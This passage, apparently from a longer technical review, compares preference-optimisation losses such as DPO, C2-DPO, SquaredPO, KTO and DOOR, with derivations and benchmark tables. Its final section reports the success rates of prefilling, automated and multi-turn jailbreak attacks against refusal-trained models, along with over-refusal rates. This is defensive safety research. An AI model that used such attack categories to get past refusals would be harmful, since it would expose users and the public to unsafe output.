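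The reported averages match this. The team trained two InternVL3 models on about 320,000 private pairs and tracked the scaled log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, βu+ and βu−. These ended near +2 and −25 under DPO and near +10 and −20 under ACPO. ACPO therefore suppressed the dispreferred responses slightly less than DPO did, but still heavily. Under DPO, the preferred responses became more likely early in training and then lost part of that gain. They still ended more likely than under the reference model, so this is not displacement relative to the start of training.

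DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 raised the preferred responses' likelihood about half as much as ACPO did. It is also the best control for output quality. The table shows scores on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image.

| Training | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

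A constant discount achieved nearly all of ACPO's gain over DPO on the larger model but almost none on the smaller one. The ablation by Huang and colleagues does not explain the difference, because it removes the discount entirely, which only reproduces the DPO result. On a test of instruction following, the 14B model scored 0.480 before preference training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO. The team reports that ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks are statistically significant. These tests measure reliability, and the team did not test the models' responses to harmful requests.

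### What weaker suppression costs

A weaker push against y− can allow it to become more likely. The gradient on y+ also raises y− when the two responses are similar enough, and a small a− may not outweigh that effect. This happened in the gating experiments with LLaMA-7B, where the average log-likelihood of dispreferred responses changed by −0.88 under DPO and by +0.08 with the percentile gate. When the model first received extra supervised fine-tuning, the changes were +0.15 without the gate and +2.17 with it, and an increase of 2.17 makes a response almost nine times as likely.

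*Gradient-Gated DPO* treats a change closer to zero as an improvement because its aim is to prevent the collapse of y−. By that measure, a method that did not suppress dispreferred responses at all would get a perfect score.

Some evidence from supervised fine-tuning suggests that weakening the safety signal can make a model less safe. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) halved the weight on harmful examples and found that the model refused fewer harmless requests on most tests, but its scores on two safety benchmarks fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. That training had no dispreferred responses, so the result applies only by analogy. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusted the weights on both responses and reported better safety than with DPO. Changing the balance therefore doesn't necessarily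 make a model less safe, but a study has to measure safety to find out whether it does.

None of the four designs accounts for how bad y− is. A constant discount treats every pair alike, and the other three respond to probabilities, which don't measure whether an answer is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes a related method, MaPPO, that reweights the dispreferred response using prior knowledge of the rewards. In one example pair, the two responses have rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1, so there is little reason to push the second one down hard. The full push would make more sense for an unsafe answer with a reward near zero.

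## Can the probability of the pair be constrained directly?

A loss can include a penalty that grows as the pair's combined probability drifts from its starting value, so that it penalises lowering both probabilities more than moving them apart. The best-developed version is in *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), which traces the fall in both probabilities to the optimisation problem behind DPO, whereas the gradient explanation traces it to individual training steps. The final version of the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

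### A penalty that covers only the pair

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the reference model covers every possible response. Asadi and colleagues consider a problem in which it covers only S, the set of responses to the prompt that appear in the data:

maximise Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_(y in S) π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

S usually contains just y+ and y−. Their rewards are r+ and r−, and r̂ is the highest reward of any response outside S. The argument has four steps.

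1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from y+ to y− can't improve the objective. The marginal value of probability on y+ is r+ − β(u+ + 1), and on y− it is r− − β(u− + 1). Setting these equal gives β(u+ − u−) = r+ − r−.
2. The ordinary RLHF problem gives the same equation, so both problems lead to the DPO loss.
3. Unseen responses carry no penalty, so the marginal value of probability on one is simply its reward. Any probability outside the pair goes to the unseen response with reward r̂.
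4. Setting the marginal value of y+ equal to r̂ gives u+ = (r+ − r̂)/β − 1, and the same holds for y−. If r̂ is at least as high as both rewards, both log-ratios are −1 or lower, and each response keeps at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability.

The −1 arises because a response's penalty term is negative when the response is less likely than under the reference model, and it is lowest when the response has 37% of its reference probability. The sum of these terms over all responses can't be negative, because probability that leaves one response must go to another. But the sum over just the pair can be negative, so making both responses less likely can reduce the penalty.

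Here is an invented case with β = 1 and four possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, penalty on all | Optimum, penalty on pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y+ | 1 | 0.30 | 0.384 | 0.067 |
| y− | 0 | 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Unseen a | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Unseen b | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.211 | 0.917 |

Both optima have u+ − u− = 1 and therefore the same DPO loss, 0.313, even though y+ gains probability in one and loses more than three quarters of its probability in the other.

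The assumption that some unseen response is at least as good as y+ is mild, since the data contain only two of an enormous number of possible responses. But the result shows only that the DPO loss permits the fall, not that training leads to it. Many other problems would produce the same loss, because it depends only on a difference. The loss also doesn't include the reward r̂, so nothing in DPO directs probability to response b. If the rewards were accurate, moving almost all the probability to b would even be an improvement, but it is dangerous because the pairs contain no information about unseen responses.

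*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) supports this reading by proving that DPO has a unique optimum when the data come from a distribution that gives every response some chance of appearing. The ambiguity therefore comes from the missing comparisons.

### Two constraints

Asadi and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a second condition on the pair. For a function φ that always increases or always decreases, they require

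φ(π(y+|x)) + φ(π(y−|x)) = φ(π_ref(y+|x)) + φ(π_ref(y−|x)).

The right side is fixed, so the two probabilities can't both rise or both fall. If training has also made y+ more likely relative to y−, then the probability of y+ must have risen and that of y− must have fallen.

They propose two choices of φ. The logarithm keeps the product of the two probabilities constant, which means u+ + u− = 0. The identity function keeps their sum constant. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, β is 1, and the loss is lowest when y+ is 20 times as likely as y−.

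| Outcome | y+ | y− |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both rise | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Both fall | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Constant product | 0.063 | 0.0032 |
| Constant sum | 0.029 | 0.0014 |

All four outcomes below the reference row have the same loss under DPO. (The paper's own case of a joint fall, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of only 5, but the values above make the same point.)

If the product of the two probabilities is held constant, the probability of y− can fall only by the factor by which that of y+ rises. For example, if y+ becomes 148 times more likely, y− becomes 148 times less likely, which may not be enough if y− is dangerous. If the sum is held constant instead, the probability of y− can fall to zero, but y+ can gain at most the probability that y− had. With initial log-likelihoods of −40 for y+ and −42 for y−, y+ can become at most 14% more likely.

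### How the constraints enter the loss

The constraints become penalties, which discourage a violation but don't rule it out. For the constant product, the loss is

L = −log σ(β(u+ − u−)) + λ(u+ + u−)².

For the constant sum, the squared term is the change in log(π(y+|x) + π(y−|x)) since the start of training. The experiments use λ = 0.0002. This small value still matters because log-ratios of long responses are large and the penalty squares them. The table shows both losses, with β = 0.1, for the three outcomes in the first example of this reference that have the same DPO loss.

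| Outcome | DPO | Product penalty | Sum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall | 0.241 | 0.347 | 0.246 |
| They separate | 0.241 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| Both rise | 0.241 | 0.299 | 0.285 |

The product penalty favours separation over either a joint rise or a joint fall, whereas DPO-Shift favoured a joint rise. The sum penalty barely distinguishes separation from a joint fall here, because y+ makes up most of the sum and the penalty treats a large change in either direction as a violation.

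With the product penalty, the update weights are

a+ = βs − 2λ(u+ + u−) and a− = βs + 2λ(u+ + u−),

where s is again DPO's sigmoid factor. The ratio a+/a− starts at 1, as in DPO, and increases only after the pair has begun to lose probability. In the first row of the table it has reached 2.5. As the margin grows and s shrinks, the penalty can outweigh DPO's part of the update, and a− then becomes negative. When s is 0.05, this happens once u+ + u− is below −12.5. The loss then pushes the dispreferred response back up.

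### Tests of C2-DPO

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT for one epoch on a version of UltraFeedback with about 64,000 prompts. They tried both constraints, each with a squared and an absolute-value penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared these models' answers with a DPO model's on 200 held-out prompts, over ten random seeds. All four versions beat DPO, and the two with the product constraint did best.

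The product versions also scored higher than DPO, DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and SPPO on MT-Bench. They again beat DPO when used to train the larger OLMo-13B-SFT. The first version of the paper reported an improvement on the Reddit summaries with GPT-J, an older model, at higher sampling temperatures, which make output more random. The size of the gains is hard to judge because the paper shows the scores in charts and gives error bars only for the main head-to-head comparison.

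The comparison between constraints is also uneven because all four versions used the same λ. In the example above, that makes the product penalty for a joint fall about 20 times as large as the sum penalty. If an absolute value replaces the square, the product penalty changes a+/a− only from 1 to about 1.02 in the same example. That may still be enough, since DPO-Shift had a visible effect at a ratio of 1.01. But the paper's code listing swaps the names of the squared and absolute-value versions, so it is unclear which result belongs to which penalty.

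In the first version, titled *C-3DPO*, raising the probability of y+ did not always produce the best model, and the best performance usually came with a rise in the probability of some unseen answers. This complicates the case for constraints and resembles the refusal experiment, where filtering the pairs improved safety even though the preferred responses became less likely. The tests of C2-DPO measured helpfulness and summary quality, not safety.

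### Replacing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on C2-DPO, change the penalty in the RLHF problem itself. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, belongs to a family called f-divergences. For a function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

D_f = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t), where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

A response whose probability has not changed has t = 1 and contributes nothing. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Repeating DPO's derivation with another f gives the loss

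L = −log σ(β f′(t+) − β f′(t−)),

where f′ is the derivative of f, and t+ and t− are the values of t for the two responses. For t log t, the derivative is log t + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss.

The derivation works only if the optimal model gives every response some probability, because the loss must express the difference in rewards in terms of the two responses' probabilities. Pipano and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved functions, the optimal model does this exactly when f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. Removing the last of a response's probability then always loses more than it gains. Earlier work also required f to be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, but they show that this is unnecessary.

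A separate condition concerns displacement. Suppose f is lowest at t = c, with c no greater than 1, and the penalty covers only the responses in the data. If the reward of some unseen response is at least as high as the rewards of y+ and y−, then neither y+ nor y− can keep more than c times its reference probability at the optimum. For DPO, c is 1/e, or 0.37, as in the earlier proof. For χPO, an existing method that adds a squared term to the divergence, c is 0.57. Pipano and colleagues therefore call a function displacement-resistant if it is lowest at t = 1 or above.

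The paper describes this condition as necessary for y+ to keep its probability, but does not prove that it is sufficient. When c = 1, the paper's theorem still implies that neither response can end above its reference probability.

Their own choice, SquaredPO, has c = 1. It uses f(t) = ½(log t)², and in terms of log-ratios its loss is

L = −log σ(β(u+ e^(−u+) − u− e^(−u−))).

In the four-response case, the pair-only optimum under this divergence gives y+ a probability of 0.21 and y− a probability of 0.10. Both probabilities still fall, but y+ keeps about 70% of its probability, compared with 22% under DPO's divergence.

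The quantity u e^(−u) peaks at u = 1, where the response is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. Beyond that point, the loss has the side effect of lowering the probability of y+. It also weakly raises the probability of y− further, which is the wrong direction if y− is unsafe.

### Tests of SquaredPO

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs, with β = 0.01 for every loss. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 validation posts with those of the model before training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary.

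| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that long training did under DPO, but its win rate never moved clearly away from 50%, so it is hard to say that the model learned much. After one epoch, the usual length of a run, the three methods were about equal. DPO was barely ahead on two general chat benchmarks (7.925 to 7.924 on MT-Bench). The team used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

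Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that had become less likely in the first epoch lost more probability in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For the small model Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO.

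Part of this effect may arise because SquaredPO's push on a pair fades much sooner than DPO's. Suppose y+ stays at its reference probability while y− falls. With β = 0.01, SquaredPO's push on y− grows at first but has almost vanished by the time u− reaches −5.5, whereas DPO's push still has 97% of its initial strength. A larger β would also make DPO's push fade sooner, so a DPO run with a larger β would have been a useful control.

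### Where training would end and what each step does

The end-point explanation doesn't account for the differences between pairs. It predicts that both responses lose probability whenever a sufficiently good unseen response exists, however different y+ and y− are. But when Razin and colleagues trained on the pairs with the least similar hidden states, the preferred responses became more likely, even though better unseen answers to those prompts presumably existed. The gradient explanation predicts such differences because it depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses. It also explains cases where both responses become more likely, which the end-point result rules out under its assumption about rewards.

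The two explanations also differ on where the lost probability goes. At the end point, it goes to the unseen response with the highest reward. In a training step, its destination depends on the gradients and on which responses were already likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* points out that biases left by supervised fine-tuning can therefore shape the result. The single-token runs fit the gradient explanation better. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", probability moved at first to "Yes", though no sensible reward for that preference would rank "Yes" highest.

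Ordinary training probably stops well before the end point matters. The DPO loss on a pair with a fixed preference has no finite optimum, since widening the margin always lowers the loss. The Llama run had evidently not settled after four epochs, because nearly all the preferred responses that lost probability at first were still losing it. Displacement appears much sooner, after only about a dozen updates in the refusal experiment. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that studying optimal solutions is a major simplification, because gradient descent generally finds only a local optimum. Kong et al. go further in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, arguing that the constraints of real training can obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF.

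The end-point explanation is more useful for showing why a fall in the pair's probability may not reverse. Nothing in the DPO loss counteracts the fall, so longer training can make it worse, as it did for Llama. C2-DPO's penalty on the pair counteracts the fall at every training step, so it can have an effect before the model reaches an optimum.

The two explanations lead to opposite predictions for SquaredPO, because its end point is better than DPO's but its individual steps can be worse. If y− has fallen to u− = −1 while u+ is still zero, a+/a− is about 0.18, compared with 1 for DPO, and a lower ratio makes it more likely that y+ falls too. The milder displacement in the experiments seems to favour the end-point explanation, but it could also occur because SquaredPO's updates from each pair shrink early.

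## Does giving each response its own loss separate them?

Giving each response its own loss only partly separates the updates. A loss with separate terms for y+ and y− can depend on each likelihood separately, which DPO's can't. But the two responses still share the model's parameters, so each update contains the inner product of g+ and g−. Most of these losses also start with equal weights, like DPO, so the preferred response can lose likelihood early in training before the weights shift in its favour.

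The general form is

L = ℓ+(u+) + ℓ−(u−).

Here a+ is the rate at which the first term falls as u+ rises, and a− is the rate at which the second term rises as u− rises. The same two formulas as before give the effects on the likelihoods. If the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction, no choice of weights could raise one likelihood and lower the other.

### How the weights change during training

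Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, treat preference training as imitation of whatever produced the preferred responses. Their method, direct imitation learning (DIL), estimates how much more likely a response is under that source than under the reference model, and uses the trained model's own ratio π/π_ref as the estimate. One way to learn such a ratio is to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart. This gives the binary cross-entropy version, DIL-BCE:

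L = log(1 + e^(−u+)) + log(1 + e^(u−)), with a+ = σ(−u+) and a− = σ(u−).

Both weights start at 0.5, so the ratio a+/a− is 1, as in DPO. In the running example, y+ becomes more likely and y− less likely only if the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.875. The first step therefore lowers both log-likelihoods, y+ by 0.4η and y− by 2.1η. But a− shrinks as y− becomes less likely. At u+ = 0 and u− = −0.5, a− is 0.378 and the ratio is about 1.32, which is inside the range. If the gradients stayed the same and the steps were small, y+ would lose about 3% of its probability before starting to recover.

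The three outcomes that DPO can't tell apart look very different under this loss.

| Outcome | DPO loss | DIL-BCE loss | a+ | a− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both fall | 0.241 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.00000002 |
| They separate | 0.241 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| Both rise | 0.241 | 2.127 | 0.0000003 | 0.881 |

The DIL-BCE columns use the log-ratios from the first example, and the DPO column uses β = 0.1. DIL-BCE puts nearly all the weight on raising y+ after a joint fall and on lowering y− after a joint rise, a correction that DPO lacks.

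However, DIL-BCE's push against y− fades early. When y− has become 148 times less likely, the push has about 1.3% of its initial strength, while DPO's still has about three quarters if u+ is zero and β is 0.1. This fading may be too early if y− is dangerous, although DOOR, a method for training refusals, also uses separate losses.

### KTO and SPPO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (2024), comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people make decisions. As *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains, the theory holds that people value an outcome relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth. In simplified form, the KTO loss is

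L = λ+ σ(−u+) + λ− σ(u−).

The constants λ+ and λ− set the importance of each kind of response. The weights are a+ = λ+ σ′(−u+) and a− = λ− σ′(u−), where σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) is the slope of the sigmoid. This slope is greatest at zero, so each weight shrinks as the response's likelihood moves away from its reference value in either direction. If λ+ is 1 and y+ has fallen to u+ = −5, its weight is 0.007, compared with 0.993 under DIL-BCE. The full loss multiplies the log-ratio by β, so the weights shrink more slowly when β is small. It also compares the log-ratio with a baseline that need not be zero.

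Yuan and colleagues draw no general conclusion about KTO, because the ratio depends on λ+/λ−, which developers tune for each task and dataset.

KTO's practical advantage is that it trains on single responses labeled good or bad, rather than on pairs. A company can collect these labels from users more easily than comparisons. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, says it also works well when one label is much more common than the other.

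SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), treats training as a game in which a model tries to write answers that beat an opponent's. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge estimates how often each one would beat the model's other responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the target for a response's log-ratio as a constant times its win rate minus one half. The log-ratio here compares the new model with the one from the start of the round. If y+ has the target c and y− the target −c, the loss is

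L = (u+ − c)² + (u− + c)²,

and the weights are a+ = 2(c − u+) and a− = 2(c + u−). Expanding the squares gives −2c(u+ − u−) + u+² + u−², plus a constant. SPPO therefore rewards a larger margin and penalises any change in either likelihood. When c is very large, the reward for the margin dominates, and SPPO behaves much like a margin loss.

However, win rates need not be symmetric. If y+ wins 70% of the time and y− wins 40%, the targets are 0.2 and −0.1 times the constant, and the ratio starts at 2. If both responses win more than half the time, a− is negative at the start and the loss pushes both up. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that these win-rate margins are uncalibrated and adjusts them for how similar in meaning the two responses are.

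Yuan and colleagues calculate that SPPO's ratio is always above 1, which makes it easier for y+ to rise but harder for y− to fall. However, their derivation uses plain log-likelihoods where the published loss uses log-ratios. With c = 100 and log-likelihoods of −40 and −42, their formula gives a ratio of 2.41. With log-ratios, the ratio starts at 1 and reaches only 1.28 after the joint fall in the table. SPPO did raise y+ and lower y− in their TL;DR runs, but the published loss gives less reason to expect this than their formula does.

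### The density-ratio losses

DIL-BCE is one of several losses that come from density-ratio estimation, a branch of statistics that estimates how much more likely an observation is under one distribution than another. Xiao and colleagues give two others, DIL-UKL and DIL-LSIF, which measure the error in the ratio differently. All three use dispreferred responses as stand-ins for samples from the reference model, an assumption that *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) restates when it describes the method. The assumption is rarely exact, because even if the reference model wrote both responses, the dispreferred one is the worse of the two and so not a typical sample.

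*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO; Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) assumes that the reference model's output is a mixture of good and bad responses. It trains the model to match the good part, so that what remains of the mixture matches the bad part. Unlike DPO, DDRO doesn't assume that scores assigned to each response can explain the judges' choices. If judges tend to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores fits, but DDRO can still learn which responses people label as good. Like KTO, it needs no pairs. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the model approaches the distribution of good responses as the data grow, provided the model can represent it, but their theorem describes the optimum, not how the model changes during training.

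Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the weights for this family in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*. The table compares them with those of KTO and SPPO, assuming equal λ for KTO and c = 100 for SPPO. Every ratio starts at 1.

| Loss | a+ | a− | Ratio at u+ = 0, u− = −0.5 | Ratio at u+ = 0, u− = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2(c − u+) | 2(c + u−) | 1.01 | 1.03 |
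| KTO | λ+ σ′(−u+) | λ− σ′(u−) | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−u+) | σ(u−) | 1.32 | 10.5 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | e^(u−) | 1.65 | 20 |
| DDRO | 1 | e^(u−)/(2 − e^(u−)) | 2.30 | 39 |
| DIL-LSIF | e^(u+) | e^(2u−) | 2.72 | 403 |

The ratios diverge quickly, and a fast rise is not always good. In the running example, DDRO and DIL-LSIF are already above the upper limit of 1.875 at u− = −0.5, so y− would start to become more likely again. The weight on y− would then recover, which limits the ratio's rise. Another weakness of DIL-LSIF is that its push on y+ shrinks as y+ loses probability, which is when the push is most needed.

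DDRO's formula assumes that half of the reference model's responses are good, so its a− grows without limit as the probability of y− approaches twice its value under the reference model. A 40-token response reaches that point if its typical token becomes 1.7% more likely. This may help explain the sudden gradient spikes that Higuchi and Suzuki saw during training. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) traces DDRO's instability partly to the density ratio itself and replaces it with a more stable relative ratio.

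Higuchi and Suzuki's own remedy was to pass each term of the loss through a log-sigmoid, which also changes the weights. Under the same assumption, a+ becomes e^(u+)/(2 + e^(u+)) and a− becomes e^(u−)/(4 − e^(u−)). Their ratio still starts at 1, but at u+ = −5, a+ is now only 1% of its initial value. The version they trained therefore does less to raise u+ after it has fallen than the simple formula implies.

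Bregman preference optimization (BPO) is a margin loss, although it also uses density ratios and Chen and colleagues group it with the separate losses. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write it as a function of a single quantity, R = e^(−β(u+ − u−)). The two weights are therefore always equal, and DPO's three cases apply unchanged. In the version they recommend, both weights equal β(R^(k+1) + R^(−k))/4, where k is a constant that developers choose. With k = 0.5 and β = 0.1, both weights are 0.51β after a margin gain of 13, compared with 0.21β in DPO. BPO can thus update more strongly than DPO on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while still weighting the two responses equally.

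### What happened to the likelihoods

Xiao and colleagues tracked likelihoods while training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The likelihood of preferred responses fell less under the DIL losses than under DPO or SimPO, a margin loss that averages log-likelihoods over tokens, and the margin over dispreferred responses still grew. Some decline remained, since their plot caption refers to the "smallest decline", although they describe the result as preventing the decline.

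Chen and colleagues compared DPO with DIL-BCE on the same model. Both widened the margin, but DIL-BCE lowered the likelihood of the dispreferred responses without continuing to lower that of the preferred ones. This separation came after an initial transient, as the starting ratio of 1 would suggest. The ratio then stayed well inside the range that allows separation.

Giving each response its own loss did not guarantee that the likelihoods would separate. On Pythia-2.8B, DDRO could leave the range and fail to separate them, and on Mistral-7B it failed outright. Higuchi and Suzuki report benchmark scores for DDRO but no likelihoods.

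### Does separation improve the answers?

The case for DIL is strongest in mathematics. Xiao and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 28.13 | 46.32 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 38.67 |
| KTO | 36.58 | 38.99 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 46.93 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.74 | 48.82 |
| DIL-LSIF | 32.19 | 48.98 |

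Both models got better at mathematics with DIL and worse with DPO. But CPO and SLiC-HF, which add a likelihood term to a margin loss, did about as well as DIL, so the gain may come from extra weight on y+ rather than from separate terms. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the DIL model's output to the dataset's preferred summary in 60.3% of comparisons, against 58.9% for CPO and 57.6% for DPO.

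The results differ in open conversation. Kim and colleagues list scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After correction for length, KTO won 34.1% of comparisons, DPO 48.2% and SimPO 53.7%. The highest score, 55.9%, came from a margin loss, BPO applied to SimPO. CPO also scored 34.1% and SLiC-HF 33.9%, so KTO's separate terms are not the obvious cause of its low score. These scores fit the Eurus team's view that a fall in the preferred response's likelihood matters less in conversation than in mathematics.

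KTO does better in other comparisons. In its own paper, KTO matched or beat methods that use pairs. Higuchi and Suzuki trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on unpaired data, with Llama3-70B-Instruct as the judge. KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval's length-corrected score for all four, by 66.4% to 52.8% on LLaMA 7B. However, they used a learning rate ten times as high for KTO, so the losses are not the only difference.

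They also compared DDRO with DPO by splitting pairs into single labelled responses. DDRO scored higher on AlpacaEval for all four models, with 59.7% to DPO's 55.6% on LLaMA 7B, but slightly lower on GSM8K and on a test of general knowledge for three of the four. Most of those scores were close to guessing or to zero, so they are weak evidence about either loss.

SPPO's paper reports significant gains over DPO and IPO on several chat benchmarks, though all its training used UltraFeedback.

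Chen and colleagues report the clearest case of a separate loss doing worse than DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE averaged 43.72 over six benchmarks, the lowest of the seven losses they tried, while DPO averaged 44.80 and SimPO 45.52. Much of the gap to DPO came from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where DIL-BCE scored 41.33 and DPO 44.32, with standard errors below half a point. DDRO and DIL-LSIF scored slightly higher than DPO on average. On Mistral-7B, where DIL-BCE had separated the likelihoods, it averaged 36.39, nearly the same as the 36.36 that SimPO reached with a shared margin.

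## Do decoupled losses make models safer?

Only a few studies have tested how decoupled losses affect safety, and the results are mixed. Plain DPO already makes models much safer when each pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, so a new loss can improve safety less than the refusal experiment might suggest. The clearest benefit so far comes from Suan, a loss from September 2026. Models trained with it refuse far fewer harmless requests than DPO models, but they answer harmful requests somewhat more often.

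### DOOR and W-DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO does more to suppress harmful answers than to reinforce refusals. Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), has a separate term for each response:

L = −log π(y+|x) − (2/β) log σ(−βu−).

Here y+ is a refusal and y− a harmful answer. The term for y+ is the ordinary supervised loss. The term for y− comes from negative preference optimization, a method for making a model unlearn text. Differentiating the loss gives the update weights

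a+ = 1 and a− = 2σ(βu−).

At the start u− is zero, so a− is 1 and the ratio a+/a− is 1, as in DPO. After that, a− shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely, while a+ never changes. With β = 0.5, the value in the experiments, a− is 0.36 at u− = −3 and 0.01 at u− = −10. (The gradient printed in the paper leaves out the factor of 2, which would make a− start at 0.5.)

In the running example, where the ratio must lie between 1.2 and 1.875, DOOR enters the range when y− is about half as likely as under the reference model. It reaches the upper limit when y− is about 7.5 times less likely than under the reference model, and if the gradients stayed the same, the probability of y− would settle there. A refusal and a harmful answer usually have less in common than the two responses in this example, so the limit should be higher and the suppression stronger.

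The penalty on y− is bounded. Even if the probability of y− fell to zero, the loss would drop by only about 2.8. The obvious alternative, gradient ascent on the harmful answers, has no such limit, and a model the team trained that way produced gibberish.

A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power 1/5. A token that is 32 times as likely under the DPO-trained model therefore gets a weight of 2. In practice, words such as "cannot" get high weights.

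W-DOOR also applies the penalty to each harmful token separately, which can keep a− much larger. Suppose a 40-token harmful answer has reached u− = −20, spread evenly over its tokens. DOOR's a− has fallen to about 0.0001, but each token's log-ratio is only −0.5, so W-DOOR still gives each token a weight of 0.88. Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR was better at suppressing the later parts of harmful answers. They credit the weights on refusal tokens, but the token-by-token penalty could have the same effect.

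### How much of DOOR's gain comes from the data?

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 400 harmful prompts. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy trained to comply wrote the harmful answers, so every pair contained one of each. In the refusal experiment, most pairs contained two refusals. The team also mixed in 400 harmless examples with a supervised loss, and this loss made up 80% of the total weight.

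They also augmented the data to train the model to break off a harmful answer that had already begun. This helps directly against prefilling attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with Llama's result before Gemma's. The last column shows accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

| Training | Prefilling attacks | Automated attacks (average of two) | Multi-turn attacks | HellaSwag |
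|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 34.6 | 25.3 / 14.4 | 52.1 / 55.4 | 57.7 / 53.6 |
| Supervised, augmented | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.0 / 8.8 | 51.1 / 50.5 | 56.4 / 51.3 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.6 / 9.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 | 56.4 / 47.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.4 / 6.1 | 48.9 / 52.5 | 56.5 / 50.4 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 57.3 / 50.7 |

DOOR did better than DPO against prefilling and automated attacks. But the supervised baseline, which uses the same refusals and augmentation but no penalty on harmful answers, achieved nearly all of DOOR's gain against prefilling. The penalty made more difference against automated attacks, where it cut the success rate by about a third.

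Augmentation helped every method against prefilling, but it helped DPO less than it helped supervised training, so the loss still matters. The benefit seems to come from a constant push towards refusals. DPO's push weakens as the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses grows, so the model learns less from the augmented examples.

The multi-turn results are noisier because each model was tested on only about 100 conversations, which gives a sampling error of about five points. W-DOOR's gain on Gemma is large enough to stand out from the noise, but DOOR did worse than DPO on that model. The Llama comparison also included a public model trained with Representation Rerouting, which alters a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful text. That model stopped more multi-turn and automated attacks than W-DOOR, although its training data resembled one of the benchmarks.

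The over-refusal results are harder to use because it's unclear which prompts they cover. Zhao and colleagues report refusal rates on XSTest, a benchmark that contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts for contrast. For Llama, the rate was 40.9% before training, 45.6% after DPO, 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR. They describe the test set as 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. All the reported rates match a whole number of refusals out of 450, and several don't match any whole number out of 250 or 350.

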